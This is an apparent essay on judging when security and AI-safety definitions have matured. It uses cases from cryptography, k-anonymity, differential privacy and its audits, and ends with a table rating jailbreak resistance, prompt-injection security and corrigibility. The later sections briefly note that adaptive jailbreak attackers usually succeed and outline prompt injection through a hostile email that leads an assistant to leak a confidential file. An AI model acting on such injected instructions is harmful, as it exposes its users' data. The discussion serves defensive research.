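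Revisions to a maturing definition should get smaller. In 1990 and 1991, cryptographers were deciding whether an attacker should get decryptions at all. By 2009, the open question was whether to forbid the attacker from requesting decryption of the challenge or to allow the request but not count the win. But people may make small repairs because they are reluctant to admit that a definition needs a large one. Privacy researchers refined k-anonymity, a rule for publishing personal data, more than a dozen times without removing its main fault. In Rogaway's experience, definitions evolve more than people imagine and the process never really ends, so even a mature definition may change.

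Outsiders should also be able to use a definition to find faults quickly. Rogaway quickly broke the NSA's Dual Counter Mode, which the agency had described as the product of a year and a half of work, but he was not an outsider to the definition he used. The break of OCB2, which Rogaway designed, is more independent evidence, but it is mixed. Inoue and Minematsu could show that their forgeries broke the scheme because the definition specified exactly what counted as a forgery, but nobody had found the flaw for 14 years. Developers of an AI specification could test this directly by planting a fault in a system, giving outsiders the specification, and measuring how long they take to find the fault.

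### Signals that mislead

A specification's age is evidence that it has matured only if capable people have been attacking it the whole time. Nine years passed between the proof of Bluetooth pairing and the attack on it. AI models have also recently made it much easier to look for attacks. As Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*, US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use.

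The agencies did not name the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used on the web, are probably broken or significantly weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one of these curves was broken. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. If Valsorda is right, the years of failed attacks on these curves mostly showed the limits of the attackers.

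Wide adoption is also poor evidence that a specification has matured. According to Koblitz and Menezes, about one Bluetooth product ships each year for every two people in the world, yet the 2018 attack worked on every implementation. Companies often adopt a standard because others have, so a million users may all be relying on the judgement of a few early adopters.

A proof shows that a system meets a definition, but not that the definition is right. Koblitz and Menezes separate four things that can fail: the description of the system, the definition, the assumptions, and the proof. Bluetooth had a wrong description, the early analysis of TLS left out padding, SIKE relied on a false assumption, and OCB2's proof contained a mistake.

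High benchmark scores have misled AI researchers in particular. Schwinn and colleagues attribute a decade of slow progress in robustness largely to the pursuit of better scores without rigorous evaluation. One check used for image classifiers is to let the attacker change the input without limit. In early 2025, they wrote that this check doesn't work for language models, because automated attacks often failed even against undefended models. A high score could therefore mean that the attack was weak. Adaptive attacks have improved since then, but a score should still be reported with a description of the attacker.

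### When only the assumption changes

A definition can be mature even as confidence in the assumptions behind a system falls. This happened on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography. NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers are ML-KEM, for key agreement, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Like CKKS, both rely on the difficulty of recovering a secret s from b = a · s + e when the small error e is unknown. For efficiency, the standards use blocks of n numbers with extra algebraic structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks ignore this structure and treat the problem as if it were as hard as the general one.

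Anthropic's new quantum algorithm exploits the structure. For k blocks of size n, its running time grows roughly as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial growth, which is faster than any polynomial in n but much slower than exponential growth. For example, n^(log₂ n) rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰ as n goes from 256 to 1,024, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴. (These numbers illustrate only the shape of the growth and are not estimates of the attack's cost.)

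Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest version of either standard. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are already far too demanding to be practical.

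The standards also gain strength by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, and the new algorithm's running time rises steeply with the number of blocks. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce this slowdown. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break.

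Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Both can be right, because an attack that is useless today may still lead to a better one. Soghoian points out that NIST seems to have meant only the published lattice research, not the discoveries that AI companies disclosed privately. NIST also plans to retire older encryption faster.

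New evidence about how hard the underlying problem is did not require changing the security definitions for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM must still withstand an attacker who can request decryptions, and ML-DSA must still prevent forged signatures. A version record should therefore date its definition and its assumptions separately, so that a reader can see when only the evidence for an assumption has changed.

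Failed attacks are also informative. Valsorda found the lattice result reassuring because it shows that AI companies are examining these standards and that this is the best attack they found. CIRG drew a similar conclusion about lattices without the extra structure, for which Anthropic reported no better attacks. Such conclusions depend on how hard the companies tried, so CIRG asked them to publish what they attempted, what withstood attack and how much effort they spent. It also recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. Similarly, an AI developer who relies on a filter to catch hidden instructions should be able to replace the filter without rewriting the specification.

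### From k-anonymity to differential privacy

Among the properties that matter for AI, privacy of the data used to compute a statistic or train a model has the most mature definition. That definition replaced a family of earlier ones that were popular and easy to explain but wrong.

Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity in 1998 to prevent readers of published tables of personal records from recognising people by combining ordinary facts. In the 2010 US census, for example, census block, age and sex were enough to single out 44% of the population. A table is k-anonymous if every row matches at least k − 1 others on such identifying columns. Publishers achieve this by making values less precise, such as by replacing an exact age with a ten-year range.

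If five rows match but all five patients have the same disease, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns the diagnosis. *Classification and Evaluation the Privacy Preserving Data Mining Techniques* (2011) describes how researchers first responded with ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least ℓ well-represented values of the sensitive column. But ℓ-diversity ignores how similar the values are, so a group with five different stomach diseases would pass. Researchers then proposed t-closeness, which requires the distribution of values in each group to be close to that in the whole table.

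All three definitions fail when somebody combines separately published tables. Suppose a patient visits two hospitals that both publish their records. The patient's group has asthma, flu and diabetes in one table, and diabetes, gout and measles in the other. Only diabetes appears in both, which reveals the diagnosis. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) found considerable leaks of this kind under all three definitions. The stricter definitions also made the data less useful. On one database, k-anonymity with k = 10 produced groups of about 45 people on average, while adding t-closeness raised the average to nearly 1,300.

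Defenders of k-anonymity replied that experts could identify the risky columns, and treating every column as identifying seemed safest. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, proved that k-anonymity can fail even then if the publisher blurs values no more than necessary. Suppose two rows match, and the publisher has hidden whether each person is old. If both were old, or neither was, the publisher would not have needed to hide it, so exactly one of them is old.

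Cohen also attacked a real table about students on edX, Harvard and MIT's online learning platform. Experts had anonymised it with k = 5 to comply with US privacy law. Cohen used LinkedIn to identify three of the students and showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. Publishers had kept using k-anonymity long after security researchers lost faith in it, partly because the publishers blamed the success of earlier attacks on poor anonymisation.

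The refinements all looked at the published table, which doesn't show how the publisher decided what to blur. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, is instead a property of the procedure that produces the output. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the general form. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set A of possible outputs,

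Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or removing your record makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. The term δ allows for a very small chance of a worse leak. A hospital publishing the number of patients with a disease can add random noise to the true count. One person changes the count by at most 1, so noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.1, the published number is typically off by about ten, which hardly matters for a national statistic but makes a small village's count useless.

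The definition is equivalent to a limit on attacks. Let A be the set of outputs that convince an attacker that you are in the data. The inequality then becomes

Pr[attacker says "in" when you are in] ≤ e^ε · Pr[attacker says "in" when you are out] + δ

Because A can be any set, the guarantee covers every attacker, including one who knows all the other records and has unlimited computing power. Later processing of the output can't weaken the guarantee. When outputs are combined, their privacy losses at worst add up, so if two hospitals each publish a table with ε = 0.1, a patient who visited both has a guarantee with ε = 0.2.

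### Audits of differential privacy

Auditors use this inequality in reverse. If an attacker does better than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a method, with a claimed ε of 0.21, for training a classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers trained 100,000 models on the usual data and 100,000 more with one mislabelled picture added. Their attack flagged 4,922 of the models that had seen the extra picture and 174 of those that hadn't. If ε were 0.21, an attack with 174 false alarms could make only about 216 correct detections. After allowing for chance, the researchers concluded that ε was above 2.79.

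The code had divided by the batch size one time too many, so it added far too little noise. The method had outperformed earlier ones by a factor of 30, which was itself suspicious. Training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

Faulty code is common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes an analysis that found most versions of one popular technique were not differentially private at all. Some audits detect a violation but badly underestimate its size. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) compared auditing methods on faulty training code that claimed an ε of 1.27. In one case every method detected a violation, but only one showed that ε was above 35, which means practically no protection.

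Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. Their tool runs the code twice with the same random numbers, on two datasets that differ in one record. If a step that should not depend on the data gives different results, the tool has found a leak. It also checks whether one record changes a result by more than the programmer declared. They argue that most violations in practice come from mistakes in how programmers connect the parts, rather than from the basic methods of adding noise.

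Although these bugs are bad for users, they count in the definition's favor, because auditors can use it to decide which libraries are wrong. The definition doesn't cover everything that happens on a real computer, though. Cebere and colleagues list floating-point arithmetic among the sources of leaks, since computers round the random numbers that the mathematics treats as exact. As with timing attacks on encryption, the proof relies on an assumption that doesn't hold on a real machine.

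### What counts as one record

What counts as "one person's record" is clear in a table of patients but not in text. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown et al., 2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob mentions it to Charlie, and later asks Alice who will have custody of her children. If each message is a record, removing Alice's first message still leaves two others that reveal the divorce. If each user's messages form a record, removing all of Alice's still leaves Bob's.

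The protection weakens as more people share a secret. With ε = 1 per user and δ = 0, the guarantee for a secret that 300 users mention is ε = 300, which is meaningless. Yet more than 300 journalists confidentially discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publication. Brown and colleagues conclude that no fixed number of people makes a secret public, and that differential privacy alone can't guarantee privacy in language models.

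The cat-and-dog example from Villa and colleagues involves the same arithmetic. Anything a model learns from a million people can have a large effect on its answers, and differential privacy can't distinguish common knowledge from a widely shared secret.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of record matters. Google trained this language model with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeated sequences count as separate records. A document could appear in the training data up to seven times. If each copy fits into one sequence, seven copies weaken the guarantee for that document to about ε = 14. Ignoring δ, this guarantee allows the document to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e¹⁴, which is over a million.

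This is a worst-case bound, and the model did much better in tests. Sinha and colleagues gave it the beginnings of about a million training passages and found no case in which it reproduced the continuation. But the protection lowered the model's performance, which they compare to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On a test of general knowledge, the model scored 11%, while a recent model of the same size without this protection scored 40%.

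*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) finds that most papers on private synthetic text don't say what counts as a record. It describes treating all of a user's data as one record as perhaps the most meaningful choice, but acknowledges that secrets can still leak. Ideally, the definition would protect each secret wherever it appears, but nobody knows how to divide text into secrets reliably. The formula for differential privacy has stayed much the same since 2006, but two developers who both report ε = 2 may be promising very different things if they define a record differently. Anyone who publishes an ε for a language model should also state what counts as a record.

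### Rating six AI properties

The table rates differential privacy and five other properties on the six signals, as of late 2026. Ratings with an asterisk are the author's judgement, made where the published evidence is thin or mixed. The others follow fairly directly from published proofs, tests or arguments.

| Property | Separate definitions agree | Practical systems meet it | Holds when combined | New attacks fall inside the model | Revisions get smaller | Outsiders find faults quickly | Main evidence |
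|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Strong | Strong for statistics, partial for language models | Strong | Strong* | Strong for tables, weak for text* | Strong | Audits find faulty code, but the record is unsettled for text |
| Norm-bounded robustness | Weak* | Partial | Weak* | Weak | Partial* | Strong | The best classifier labels 75% of attacked pictures correctly, and real attackers ignore the limit |
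| Jailbreak resistance | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak* | Weak* | Partial* | Adaptive attackers usually succeed, and judges disagree about harm |
| Prompt-injection security | Weak* | Partial | Partial | Partial* | Weak* | Partial* | Rules outside the model work for some tasks |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Weak* | Weak* | Weak* | Partial* | Partial* | Partial* | ARC found counterexamples to the main proposals |
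| Corrigibility | Weak | Weak* | Weak* | Partial* | Weak | Partial* | Researchers still disagree about the list of conditions |

Norm-bounded robustness, which limits how far an attacker may change a picture, rates strongly for finding faults because anyone can run an attack and count the errors. But the definition is still a poor guide to security. Researchers have kept much the same rules for years partly because those rules made scores easy to compare, so their stability doesn't by itself show that the specification has matured.

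The requirement in eliciting latent knowledge hasn't changed much since 2021 either, but its rating is only partial because no method has met it and researchers can't agree on which counterexamples are plausible. Corrigibility is even less settled, since researchers changed its conditions in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The weak rating for practical systems is still a judgement, because the 2025 impossibility proof covers only some designs.

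The ratings for jailbreaks rely heavily on tests from 2025, and newer models may resist attacks better. That wouldn't improve the definition much, though, because judges would still disagree about what is harmful.

Definitions of security against prompt injection have the best chance of becoming as mature as differential privacy, because a program can check whether an assistant sent a confidential file to an outsider, and some defences don't require the model to resist the attack. But Villa and colleagues' game dates from 2026 and can't yet describe a case where the user is honest and one email is hostile. The best evidence of progress would be for another group to write its own definition, starting from the actions an agent may take, and prove that it agrees with the game. If the two disagree, systems that meet only one would show what still needs work.
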